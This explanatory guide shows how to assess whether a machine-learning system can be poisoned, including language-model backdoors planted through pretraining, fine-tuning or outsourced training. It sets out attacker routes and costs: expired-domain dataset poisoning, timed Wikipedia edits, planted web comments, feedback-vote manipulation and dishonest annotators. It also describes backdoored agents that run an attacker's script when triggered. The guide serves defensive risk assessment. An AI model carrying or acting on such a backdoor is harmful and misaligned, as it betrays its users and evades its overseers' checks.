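# Judging whether a machine-learning system can be poisoned: access to training data, models from outside, and outsourced training

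## What a poisoning attack needs in order to succeed

To build a machine-learning model, somebody collects example data and runs a training procedure that adjusts the model until its outputs fit that data. The model is then used on new inputs. A poisoning attack tampers with the training, through either the data or other models that feed into it, to change how the model behaves later. The attacker doesn't need to break into the machine that runs the model, because supplying part of what the model learns from can be enough.

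Attackers have tried to poison systems outside the laboratory. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes three cases in its taxonomy of attacks on AI. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016, spammers sent millions of emails to try to spoil Gmail's spam filter, and somebody submitted near-copies of a piece of ransomware to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, which then misclassified that ransomware family. NIST still considers poisoning difficult to mount in the real world, since the attacker needs some control over training. Outsiders had that control over Tay, Gmail and VirusTotal because these systems kept learning from whatever they received. Many systems do not, so whether one can be poisoned has to be judged system by system.

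### A spam filter as the running example

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack on SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads. In the paper's scenario, an organisation runs the filter for all its staff and retrains it every week or so on the mail they receive. Each training message is labelled as spam or legitimate, perhaps from users' reports.

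Training here is little more than counting. For each word the filter works out a score:

score = (share of spam containing the word) ÷ (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it)

A word scores 1 if it occurs only in spam and 0 if it occurs only in legitimate mail. For each new message, the filter combines the scores of the most informative words into one number. By default, it labels the message legitimate if that number is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise. Using a trained model on new inputs in this way is called inference.

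Suppose the training set holds 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate messages, and the word "tender" occurs in 40 of the legitimate messages and in no spam. The word's spam score is 0. An attacker then sends 40 spam messages that contain the word. After the next retraining, its score is about 0.49 (leaving out a smoothing step), although nobody has tampered with the filter itself.

A filter built today might instead start from a large language model, and poisoned data can enter at two stages of its training. In pretraining, the model's developer trains it at length on general text, much of it from the web. In fine-tuning, the organisation trains it further on a smaller, more specific dataset, in this case its own labelled mail.

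### Indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor poisoning

Indiscriminate poisoning, which NIST calls availability poisoning, makes the model worse on inputs in general. Nelson and colleagues did it to SpamBayes by sending spam full of ordinary vocabulary, so that the filter learned to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. Adding 101 such messages to a training set of 10,000 made the filter misclassify so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing by keeping it on. The method's weakness is that the system's owner can see the damage.

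Targeted poisoning changes the output on particular inputs that the attacker chose in advance. Nelson and colleagues imagined a contractor who wants a rival's bid to land in the spam folder, and who therefore sends spam containing the rival's company, product and staff names. With 300 attack messages, and correct guesses at only 30% of the words in the target email, they changed how the filter classified 60% of their 20 targets. The attacker never touches the bid itself. The system works mostly as before on other inputs, which is why *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) describes such attacks as harder to detect. Published success rates are a weak guide for an assessor who worries about one specific input because, as the same paper points out, they are averages over many targets and hide how much harder some targets are than others.

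A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a trigger is present. The trigger can be a word, a pattern, an object or a circumstance. In the best-known demonstration, from 2017, a traffic-sign classifier labelled stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a yellow sticker. A backdoor works on any input once someone adds the trigger, unlike targeted poisoning, which affects inputs chosen in advance.

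In the spam filter, a backdoor might be a phrase that gets any message into the inbox. To plant it through the data, the attacker would need messages that contain the phrase and are labeled "legitimate". Nelson and colleagues assumed that attack mail is always labeled "spam", in which case the attacker couldn't do this. The attacker could do it if the filter trusted "not spam" clicks from accounts the attacker controls. Access to data and access to labels are therefore separate matters. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025), a risk-assessment method for owners of machine-learning systems, has a separate question for each.

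### Who trains, and what the attacker controls

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, sort the attacks in the literature by three training arrangements.

In training from scratch, the owner gathers data, starts from a model with random settings and runs the training. The attacker controls only some of the data. If the owner collects all of it in-house from trusted people, the attacker loses that control too, but few organisations can afford to do this.

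In fine-tuning, the owner downloads a model that somebody else has pretrained and trains it further on collected data. The attacker can again tamper with part of that data, or with the downloaded model itself. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a longer survey from the same research group, says this model typically comes from an untrusted source. Cinà and colleagues also discuss a targeted attack that works only if the owner does not retrain the part of the downloaded model that turns an input into features.

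In outsourced training, a client that lacks the computing power to train a model gives another party the dataset and a description of the model it wants, and gets a trained model back. A hostile trainer, or somebody who intercepts the exchange, controls the whole training procedure, and the client never learns which data went into the model. The client can still test the model before accepting it, usually by checking its accuracy on examples the trainer has not seen, so the attacker has to deliver a model that passes this test.

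Cinà and colleagues count federated learning as a special case of outsourcing. In federated learning, many participants train on their own data and send model updates to a server, which merges them. A hostile participant controls its own update but not the merged result, so it has much less power over the model than a hired trainer does.

### The conditions to judge

Five questions follow from this, in the order in which they are best asked:

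1. Who runs each stage of the training?
2. Does the attacker's poison budget reach the poison requirement?
3. Does the owner take in models, or updates to models, from outside?
4. Does the effect survive any training that comes afterwards?
5. Do the inference conditions hold once the model is in use?

The poison budget is how much poisoned material the attacker can get into training. It depends on how much the attacker can produce or post and on the inclusion probability, the chance that a planted item ends up in the final training set. The poison requirement is how much poisoned material the attack needs to succeed. Judging whether an attack is feasible requires comparing the two in the same unit.

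A poisoning rate is the poisoned share of all training material, but the share of examples can differ greatly from the share of tokens (words or pieces of words). In one of the SpamBayes experiments, the attack mail made up 2% of the messages, but those messages were so long that they held 6.4 times as many tokens as the whole original dataset, or about 86% of the total. With language models, a low rate can often mean a large amount of text. In a pretraining set of 100 billion tokens, a rate of 0.1% is 100 million tokens that somebody has to write and place. Percentages may also be the wrong measure. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) argues that the number of samples an attack needs hardly grows with the training set.

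Models from outside need a separate assessment because they may already be poisoned. An owner can check every line of the fine-tuning data and still start from a downloaded model that contains a backdoor, and measuring the poisoning rate of that data won't detect it.

The evidence is mixed on whether a backdoor survives later training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned only the pretraining data of small language models, then used clean data to train them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor, which made the agent download and run an attacker's script, survived all the later stages. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that a clean round of preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, disabled a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. The two results do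 not contradict each other, because the poison was added at different stages and the models learned different tasks, but it is not safe to assume by default that later training will remove a backdoor or that the backdoor will persist.

The inference conditions are whatever must hold while the model is in use. Targeted poisoning needs the chosen input to appear in roughly the form the attacker expected, and a backdoor needs its trigger to be present. NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the inputs at use, but a system closed to outside inputs can still be vulnerable, because its own users may supply the trigger. It is therefore better to ask whether the trigger will occur from any source than whether an attacker can supply it. One trigger that Hu and colleagues tested was a file path containing a company's name, which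 appears in the victim's own requests during normal work. In their largest model, this trigger set off the backdoor at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 10.5% for a rare string of symbols that the attacker had to plant.

Knowledge of the system helps an attacker but isn't required, so the list omits it. An attacker without it can often train a substitute model on similar data, build the poison against that model and rely on the effect to carry over to the real one. Hu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the model's design, the clean data or the later training. Secrecy about these things is therefore a poor reason to rate an attack as infeasible.

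The table lists what each type of attack depends on in each arrangement. If further training follows an attack, the attack's effect must survive that training too.

| Type of attack | Training from scratch | Fine-tuning a downloaded model | Outsourced training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate | Budget reaches requirement; the owner misses or tolerates the damage | The same, counted in the fine-tuning data | The model passes the acceptance test, which a drop in accuracy normally prevents |
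| Targeted | Budget reaches requirement; the chosen input turns up | The same, counted in the fine-tuning data, or a download that already carries the effect; the chosen input turns up | The model passes the acceptance test; the chosen input turns up |
| Backdoor | Budget reaches requirement; the trigger occurs | The same, counted in the fine-tuning data, or a download that already carries the backdoor; the trigger occurs | The model passes the acceptance test; the trigger occurs |

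Researchers have not tested every combination of attack and arrangement equally. According to Cinà and colleagues, backdoor attacks have been carried out in all three arrangements. They knew of no targeted attack staged through outsourced training but saw nothing to prevent one, so the case for that combination rests more on reasoning than on experiment. Indiscriminate attacks mostly do not fit outsourcing, with some exceptions that make the model unfair, slow or expensive to run without affecting its accuracy. An acceptance test that measures only accuracy would miss these.

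### Why the question of the trainer comes first

The right-hand column of the table omits the poison budget because a hostile trainer already has all the training data and can poison as much of it as the attack needs, or leave the data alone and alter the model directly. Filters, inclusion probability and who assigns the labels don't matter here, because they only constrain an outsider trying to get poisoned data into the training set. The attack must still pass the acceptance test, survive any training the client adds afterwards and work under the inference conditions.

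Outsourcing training also leaves the client with fewer defences. Cinà and colleagues divide defences into cleaning the data before training, making the training procedure more robust, and inspecting the model afterwards. The client can rely only on inspection, and an ordinary accuracy check is not enough, because Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored about as well on clean inputs as the unpoisoned ones.

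An assessor who starts with the data can therefore do careful work and get the wrong answer. Suppose the organisation with the spam filter locks down its mail archive, finds that no outsider can add to it, and sends the archive to a contractor for training. It correctly estimates that an outsider's budget is close to zero, but the contractor could still poison the model. A scoring scheme can make the mistake worse. Shapira and colleagues multiply the scores for the conditions that an attack requires, so a zero on any of them brings the risk to zero. This makes sense only if the attacker needs that condition. They have the owner fill in the questionnaire separately for each type of attacker, which guards against the error as long as the list of attackers includes the trainer.

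OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, a guide from a volunteer security community, makes the same split in its decision tree with the question "Who trains/finetunes the model?" If a supplier does, the threat to consider is a manipulated model arriving through the supply chain. If the organisation itself does, the threats are poisoned data and direct tampering with the model during development.

For many current systems, the organisation and an outside supplier each run part of the training. When an organisation fine-tunes a downloaded language model on its own mail, it runs the last stage, while the supplier ran the pretraining and perhaps several stages after it. That supplier is in much the same position as a hired trainer, except that it probably did not know who the customer would be. The assessor therefore has to ask who ran each stage of training for every model in the product.

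## Estimating how much training data an outsider can supply

Once the assessor knows who ran each stage of training, the next task is to estimate an outsider's poison budget at each stage, which is the product of two numbers:

poison budget = items the outsider can place where the developer gathers data × inclusion probability

Money, time, user accounts and moderators limit how much data an outsider can post. How much of it reaches the training set depends mostly on the developer, whose filters throw away most of what a crawler collects. For years researchers paid little attention to either amount. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues noted in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that in hundreds of papers, researchers had assumed the attacker could already change the training set.

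Outsiders' data reaches training mainly through public datasets, crawled web pages, user feedback, and hired annotators. Assessors need to count what an outsider can supply through each route separately, because the number of web pages someone can supply doesn't indicate how many feedback votes they can cast.

### How open training data is in practice

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work on AI systems in industry, between 21 April and 6 July 2023. Of these, 71.6% said third parties had no access to their training data, and 6.6% said the data was open to the public. Access can mean reading the data as well as changing it, so the share of systems whose training data outsiders could change directly is probably below 6.6%.

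The 71.6% is misleading in the other direction. An owner can lock the final dataset and still have filled it from the open web. Grosse and colleagues therefore looked at where the closed datasets came from:

| Share of training data from public sources | Respondents with closed training data |
|---|---|
| None | 47.1% |
| 1–5% | 6.6% |
| 5–10% | 9.1% |
| 10–15% | 4.1% |
| 25–50% | 5.0% |
| 50–75% | 7.4% |
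| Over 75% | 10.0% |

The remaining tenth or so gave another answer or none. At least four in ten owners of "closed" data had taken some of it from sources that strangers can write to, and about one in six had taken more than half of it from such sources.

In 13 of the 16 poisoning papers that Grosse and colleagues used for comparison, the attacker altered 10–30% of the training data, and in the other three the attacker altered more. In 20 of 32 backdoor papers, the attacker also altered 10–30%. But fewer than 11% of all respondents got 10–30% of their training data from public sources, and most got either very little or a great deal from them.

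The share of a dataset that comes from public sources is an upper limit on how much of it an outsider can poison, but rarely a good estimate. If a dataset has 1 million examples and 20% come from public sources, an outsider who wants to alter 10% of the dataset must control 100,000 of the 200,000 public examples, or half of them. Systems can still be vulnerable, because some attacks need far less than 10%. But an assessor who borrows a success rate from a paper has to check that the attacker could alter as much data as the paper assumed.

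In the survey, only 4.7% of respondents gave third parties access to both the training data and the inputs the system receives in use. An attacker needs both to plant a backdoor and then trigger it personally. Exposure could be higher than this figure, because a system's own users may supply the trigger and an attacker may get around closed training data through public sources.

These figures are more than three years old. Three quarters of the respondents' companies had their headquarters in North America or Europe, a third had fewer than 50 employees, and 70 of the 271 respondents left part of the questionnaire blank. Nearly half of the respondents fine-tuned third-party models, and their answers about public sources may well leave out the data those models were trained on. A more recent user study, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026),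 had too few participants, by its own account, to support conclusions about the whole industry. The 2023 survey can help show whether an owner's answer is unusual, but it can't replace that answer, which should list every source, its share of the data in examples and in tokens, and who can write to it.

### Public datasets

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, which the maintainer publishes and each user downloads the images from. If a domain on the list has expired, anyone can buy it and serve different images to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different content at the same address.

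In 2023, an attacker could buy enough expired domains for $60 a year to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images. The same money bought at least the same share of COYO-700M, a larger set. Older datasets were cheaper to poison because more of their domains had expired. But even on the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images for under $1,000, because collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year and some domains had expired in that time.

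Controlling a domain helps an attacker only if people still download from it. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets, served no images from them, and logged the requests. In six months, they counted over 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M, and changed how a model trained on it classified a chosen image in 60% of attempts.

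An assessor should treat the prices as historical, because six of the datasets now come with cryptographic hashes. These are short fingerprints of each image that let a downloader discard anything that has changed, and the most popular download tool can check them. However, three datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes. Where hashes exist, users have a reason to skip the check, since it also discards many images with harmless changes. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes, and most of the mismatches came from harmless changes such as resizing. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes the poisoning of web-scale datasets as theoretically feasible and increasingly practical, but it still relies on this line of work, so an assessor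 should check the date of the measurements as well as the date of the document.

To estimate how many items an outsider could supply to a dataset of this kind, the assessor should multiply the number of items the developer downloaded from live addresses without checking a hash by the share of those items on domains that were for sale at the time. If the maintainer distributes the files rather than links to them, this estimate is zero, and the assessor should instead find out who could write to the source before the maintainer copied it.

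Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and volunteers undo most vandalism quickly. But developers train on periodic snapshots, and a bad edit that is live when the snapshot copies the page stays in that snapshot permanently. Snapshots follow a predictable schedule, so an attacker can time edits to be included. Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could have got into the snapshot copies of 6.5% of English articles. They did not account for bans or limits on how fast one person can edit, which they said would probably keep a real attacker well below that figure. Of the 35 other language editions they analysed, 22 were easier to poison than the English one.

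How much that matters depends on Wikipedia's share of the training set. In Dolma 3, an open corpus for training language models, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents, so poisoning 6.5% of it would affect about 0.004% of the corpus. A model for a smaller language may rely far more on Wikipedia. The assessor should ask which snapshot the developer used and whether anyone delayed it to allow time for corrections. On the English edition, editors have undone 50% of vandalism after five minutes and 90% after a day.

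### Comments on crawled pages

Most pretraining text comes from the open web at large, where an outsider can't know which pages a developer will keep. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for one common way of writing on somebody else's page, the public comment. Their method, called HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

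P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

Each probability applies only to pages that got through the previous stage.

A scan of 181,857 pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl detected comments on 3.4% of them. Common Crawl is a public copy of a large part of the web and supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3.

For the second, they worked on saved copies of web pages, since posting on real sites could have harmed people. They replaced existing comments with short questions and answers, 37.5 words long on average, then ran the program that Dolma 3's developers used to extract plain text from web pages. The program removes menus and other clutter, and sometimes comments too. The planted text survived in 71.9% of cases.

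The third probability is the chance that a page passes Dolma 3's filters. Rules about length, repetition and odd symbols kept 28.8% of the pages, two checks for English kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what remained. Multiplying these rates gives 5.5%.

The result is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.) *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. To get that many pages into the training set, an outsider must try 250 ÷ 0.0013, or roughly 190,000 pages. The table shows how many of those pages remain after each stage.

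| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left of 190,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page carries comments | 3.4% | 6,460 |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 4,645 |
| The page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 1,338 |
| The page passes the English-language checks | 40.4% | 540 |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 255 |

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl would be more documents than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3. This comparison applies only to an attacker who tries every page in the crawl, but the 0.13% probability can be used in other cases.

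### Is 190,000 the right number?

The figure of 190,000 overstates the attacker's effort because it counts every page the attacker tries, and 96.6% of those have no comments. An attacker who first looks for pages with comments has to post only about 6,500 times. Many sites would require an account. In Graf and colleagues' breakdown of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429 (23%) let people post without one. An attacker without accounts would have fewer pages to choose from but would need the same number of posts.

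Two hundred and fifty comments would probably supply far too little poison. The 250 documents in the earlier experiment averaged 1,680 tokens each, or about 420,000 in total. A comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens, so 250 comments contain about 12,500 tokens, or 3% as much. Matching the original total would take about 8,400 comments in the final training set. To get that many in, the attacker would have to post over 200,000 comments, or try some 6.4 million pages without checking them first.

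Whether 8,400 or 250 is the better estimate depends on whether an attack needs a certain number of documents or a certain amount of text. An experiment with long documents gives no reason to assume that one short blog comment counts as a document. Graf and colleagues' training runs don't settle the question, because they used far more than 250 comments. Their lowest poisoning rate was 0.001% of tokens. For their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and about 52 billion training tokens, that is 520,000 tokens of poison, or around 10,000 comments. Getting that many through the filters would take about 260,000 posts. Until somebody tests small numbers of short comments, an assessor should work with a range from several thousand posts to a few hundred thousand.

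The attack could take even more effort than the simulation suggests, because the simulation assumes that the site accepts the comment, that no moderator deletes it, and that Common Crawl copies the page again while the comment is up. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that sites may also block automated posting in ways that a saved page doesn't show. They tested only one set of filters. If a developer trains on a sample of the filtered pages, the number of the attacker's comments that reach the training data falls further, in proportion to the sample.

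The filters offer little protection specifically against poison. They kept 7.2% of ordinary comments and 5.5% of planted ones, so most of the loss comes from the kind of page that has comments. Graf and colleagues had a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which had survived, but the survival rate did not rise significantly.

A developer can get a better estimate than these figures provide by inserting marked test comments into saved pages, running its own extraction and filters, and counting the comments that remain. It then has to guess only the effect of the posting stage. An assessor of a downloaded model usually can't do this and has to ask the supplier or use HALFLIFE with a wide margin.

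### Adverts, rewriting and instruction tuning

The inclusion probability for text in paid adverts is effectively zero, however large the attacker's budget. Anyone can pay to appear on thousands of sites whose owners never approve the individual advert, but Graf and colleagues found no text adverts in over a million automatically placed ad slots in Common Crawl. In 92.9% of the slots there was only an empty placeholder, because the advert loads when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run it. They then revisited 10,000 pages with a crawler that does. Most adverts loaded, but inside sealed frames whose content stays out of the page's text. About 5.6% of the slots contained readable text, none of it written by an advertiser.

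The 0.13% figure leaves out a further stage, in which some developers now have a language model rephrase web text in cleaner prose before training on it. Graf and colleagues ran poisoned pages that had passed all the filters through such a step. Plain claims that one company's product was better than another's survived in 65.3% of pages. Harmful answers survived in 70% of cases, but the trigger meant to set them off survived in only 6.7%. Random characters and word-for-word repetition each survived about 1% of the time.

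So the inclusion probability depends on what the attacker is trying to plant. If the pipeline rewrites text, an attacker would have to post nearly 100,000 comments, instead of 6,500, to get 250 pages with an intact trigger into the training data, even before allowing for the comments' length. Rewriting removes only a third of the copies of a false claim in fluent English. A supplier's statement that it trains on rewritten text is therefore reassuring about backdoors with artificial triggers, but offers little reassurance about slanted answers.

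To test whether comments included in training data change a model, Graf and colleagues trained language models of five sizes on web text mixed with comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model preferred the favoured company. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained without these comments did so 52.5% of the time, compared with 63.7% at the lowest dose of poison and 71.5% at a dose a hundred times larger.

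They then instruction-tuned the models, which means fine-tuning them on examples of requests and good responses, without adding more poison, and most of the effect disappeared. In the largest model, the lowest dose now shifted the preference by 2.3 percentage points over a clean model, and the highest, which was a hundred times larger, shifted it by 2.6. The smallest model kept more of the effect, 7.4 of 18.6 points at the highest dose. When the poison had no question-and-answer labels, no measurable effect remained in the largest model. With only three pairs of companies and 20 test questions for each, shifts of two or three points could easily be noise.

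HALFLIFE makes it plausible that a determined outsider could get thousands of comments into a pretraining set, but the same paper's training runs suggest that this kind of poison would leave a larger model almost unchanged after instruction tuning. Judging whether a system can be poisoned therefore requires estimating the poison's effect as well as how much of it an outsider can supply. These experiments concern opinions about brands, and a backdoor may behave differently.

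### User feedback

Many chatbots have buttons for rating an answer, and some developers train on the ratings, so an outsider only needs an account to supply training data. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed in an experiment that a single ordinary user could change a model for everyone using only prompts and votes. Because a model's answers vary between tries, the user can sometimes get an unwanted answer and rate it highly. After training on the votes, the model had picked up invented facts, false financial news, and a tendency to write insecure code.

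The number of training votes an outsider can supply this way is the number of accounts they can run, times the votes each account can cast between two rounds of training, times the share of votes the developer uses. Suppose a developer collects 50,000 votes and trains on a random 5,000. If an outsider casts 50 of the collected votes from each of 20 accounts, about 100 of those 1,000 votes reach training, which is 2% of the votes used.

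A user who supplies only 2% of all votes can have much more influence over a single subject. If all 100 votes concern one obscure company, they may be the only votes about it, with none from honest users to counter them. For targeted poisoning, the assessor should therefore count votes on the targeted subject as well as votes overall. It also matters whether the developer trains on the text of the rated conversations, because the user then supplies examples as well as labels.

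### Hired annotators

Annotators label examples, rank answers or write example answers. They are insiders because they are paid for the work, but they often work for a contractor and never meet the developer. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study from an Israeli security institute, lists annotation pipelines among the routes open to attackers. Figures on how often annotators abuse their position are hard to find, so the assessor has to judge the risk from how the work is organised.

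The relevant figure is the share of final labels that one person, or a small group working together, can decide. If 20 people divide 10,000 messages equally and nobody checks them, each decides 500 labels, or 5%. If three people chosen at random label every message as spam or legitimate and the majority wins, one dishonest annotator decides the result only when the other two disagree. Two annotators working together can decide the label of any message they both receive, which is about 160 messages, or 1.6%. Where annotators write the text themselves, majority voting doesn't apply, and each person can supply as much malicious text as they can write before a reviewer notices.

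The number of separate people also needs checking. Twenty accounts at a contractor may belong to fewer than twenty people, and one hostile manager there may be able to overwrite all their work.

### What outsiders have planted, and what changed a model

Reports of poisoning "in the wild" often fail to distinguish between experiments, content that somebody placed where a model might learn from it, and models that demonstrably behaved differently afterwards. Hershkovitz presents four prominent real-world cases, including the chatbot Tay, but two of the others were research studies. One involved data on the drug warfarin. The other, listed as the poisoning of Wikipedia and LAION in 2023, was work by Carlini and colleagues, who made no edits to Wikipedia and replaced LAION images only on their own machines. They also searched two image datasets for signs that somebody else had bought expired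 domains to change the pictures, and the only match was a domain trader whose site returned advertisements.

The fourth case is the Pravda network, a group of sites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The planting is beyond doubt. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, carries a report by the misinformation tracker NewsGuard that counts 150 domains aimed at 49 countries, and 3.6 million articles in 2024. The network's purpose is inferred. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that it appeared to be aimed at chatbots more than at human readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). This is an enormous amount of text for an outsider to supply. If one article in a hundred got into a training set, that would be 36,000 documents for one year.

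The studies so far mostly don't measure whether any of this material changed a model. Many chatbots search the web while they compose an answer. If a chatbot finds a Pravda article that way and repeats it, the falsehood reaches the user but the model is unchanged, so this is not poisoning in the sense used here. NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 prompts to four chatbots and found disinformation in only 5% of answers and links to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites in 8%. They blamed gaps in the available information, not manipulation. UTS (2025), an Australian university, cites these figures as weak support for the idea that Russia is "grooming" models.

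Later, larger audits had similar results. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) put 6,000 questions to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the question was about those narratives. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) analysed 18,263 answers about the 2026 Latvian election. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6% cited sources that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 4.0% of those in Latvian. Only 1% of those citations were to the Pravda network, and most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions. The researchers attribute the pattern to how assistants select sources, partly because it did not grow stronger as the election approached.

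Studies that look for the worst case report high rates. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) covers topics that mainstream media hardly report on. On these topics, two models repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of answers. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that when the think tank Demos examined claims from a Russian propaganda outfit under EU sanctions, about one in six of 3,000 answers supported or amplified them. Both studies describe web search as the route by which the claims reached the models. The range from 5% to 70% depends a lot on which questions the researchers asked, and none of these percentages belongs in an estimate of inclusion probability.

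To show that planted content had changed a model through training, somebody would have to switch off its web search and compare it with a version trained without that content. The clearest evidence of real change is still Microsoft's chatbot Tay. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) recounts that Microsoft shut Tay down after 16 hours because trolls had led it to post offensive messages. Other incidents never become public. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 139 practitioners, found that some poisoning occurs in companies, though machine-learning attacks were less common than ordinary security problems.

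Some developers exclude suspect sources without waiting for proof. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the model's developers removed all web domains under EU sanctions from its training data, including the Pravda network's, and filtered Russian-language text by topic. Blocking a domain takes almost no effort and reduces its inclusion probability to zero, but it does not exclude the same articles when they appear on a domain not yet listed or in a comment on someone else's page.

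## Estimating how much poison is enough

The next step is to compare the amount of data an outsider could poison with the amount an attack needs. Researchers state the amount needed either as a share of the training data or as an absolute number of items. A larger dataset protects a model only if the attack needs a fixed share, because the number of poisoned items required then grows with the dataset.

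Suppose an outsider can get 1,000 items into training, and the attack needs 1% of the data. The attack works on a dataset of 50,000 items, where it needs 500, but fails on a dataset of a million, where it needs 10,000. If the attack instead needs 250 items regardless of dataset size, it works on both. A larger dataset may then even help the attacker, because a developer who collects more of the open web gives outsiders more places to put their items.

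Most older papers expressed the amount of poison as a share of the training data, often assuming 10% or more. For backdoors in language models, newer evidence mostly favours using the absolute number of poisoned examples. A share is still the better measure for damage to a model's general accuracy.

### The 250-document result

The main evidence for an absolute number is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues published in October 2025. They trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making good use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they added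 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the data, and ran the training three times with each number.

Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish, to train the model to write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it raised perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is to predict, by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. They tested no number in between, so this attack needs more than 100 documents and at most 250.

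The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, and the largest model trained on 260 billion:

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 = 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard 12 billion training tokens. If success had depended on the share of poisoned data, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to reach the same share in the 13-billion-parameter model. Poisoning 0.1% of the larger model's data, the rate in an earlier pretraining study, would have required about 155,000.

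In the main series, the models and the datasets grew together. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which might cancel out the dilution by clean data. The runs with half and double the data help separate these two effects because they changed the size of the dataset but not the model. Their results are consistent with the main series, but they cover only a fourfold range of data and only the two smaller models.

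### Varying the mixture

To test other conditions with less computation, Souly and colleagues took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and continued its training on mixtures of clean and poisoned text. The backdoor now made the model switch from English to German. Although the poisoning rate ranged from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success followed the number of poisoned examples the model had seen so far.

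The density of poisoned examples in the training data had a small effect. A model learns in steps, adjusting after each batch of examples. When the researchers put many poisoned examples in the same batch, the attack required more of them in total. They suspect the attack works only after a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data. An outsider's items would normally be spread thinly, so the attacker would need fewer of them.

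They also inserted poison about a quarter of the way through training, halfway, and just before the end. When the step size was held constant, the timing made no difference, so earlier training on clean data doesn't seem to protect a model.

Later training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. The German backdoor faded slowly over at least 1,700 further steps on clean text, at a speed that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. A short round of training on German questions with English answers, meant to imitate safety training, brought its success rate close to zero. So although 250 documents were enough to plant a behaviour in pretraining, it may take more to make the behaviour last until the model is in use.

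### Fine-tuning needs fewer examples

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. A language-switching backdoor succeeded more than 80% of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples.

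The number of poisoned examples needed does grow a little with the size of the dataset. The researchers fitted a curve to the GPT-3.5 results, which implies that a dataset a hundred times larger requires about five more. They warn that other formulas would fit almost as well, so the curve is a poor guide outside the range they tested.

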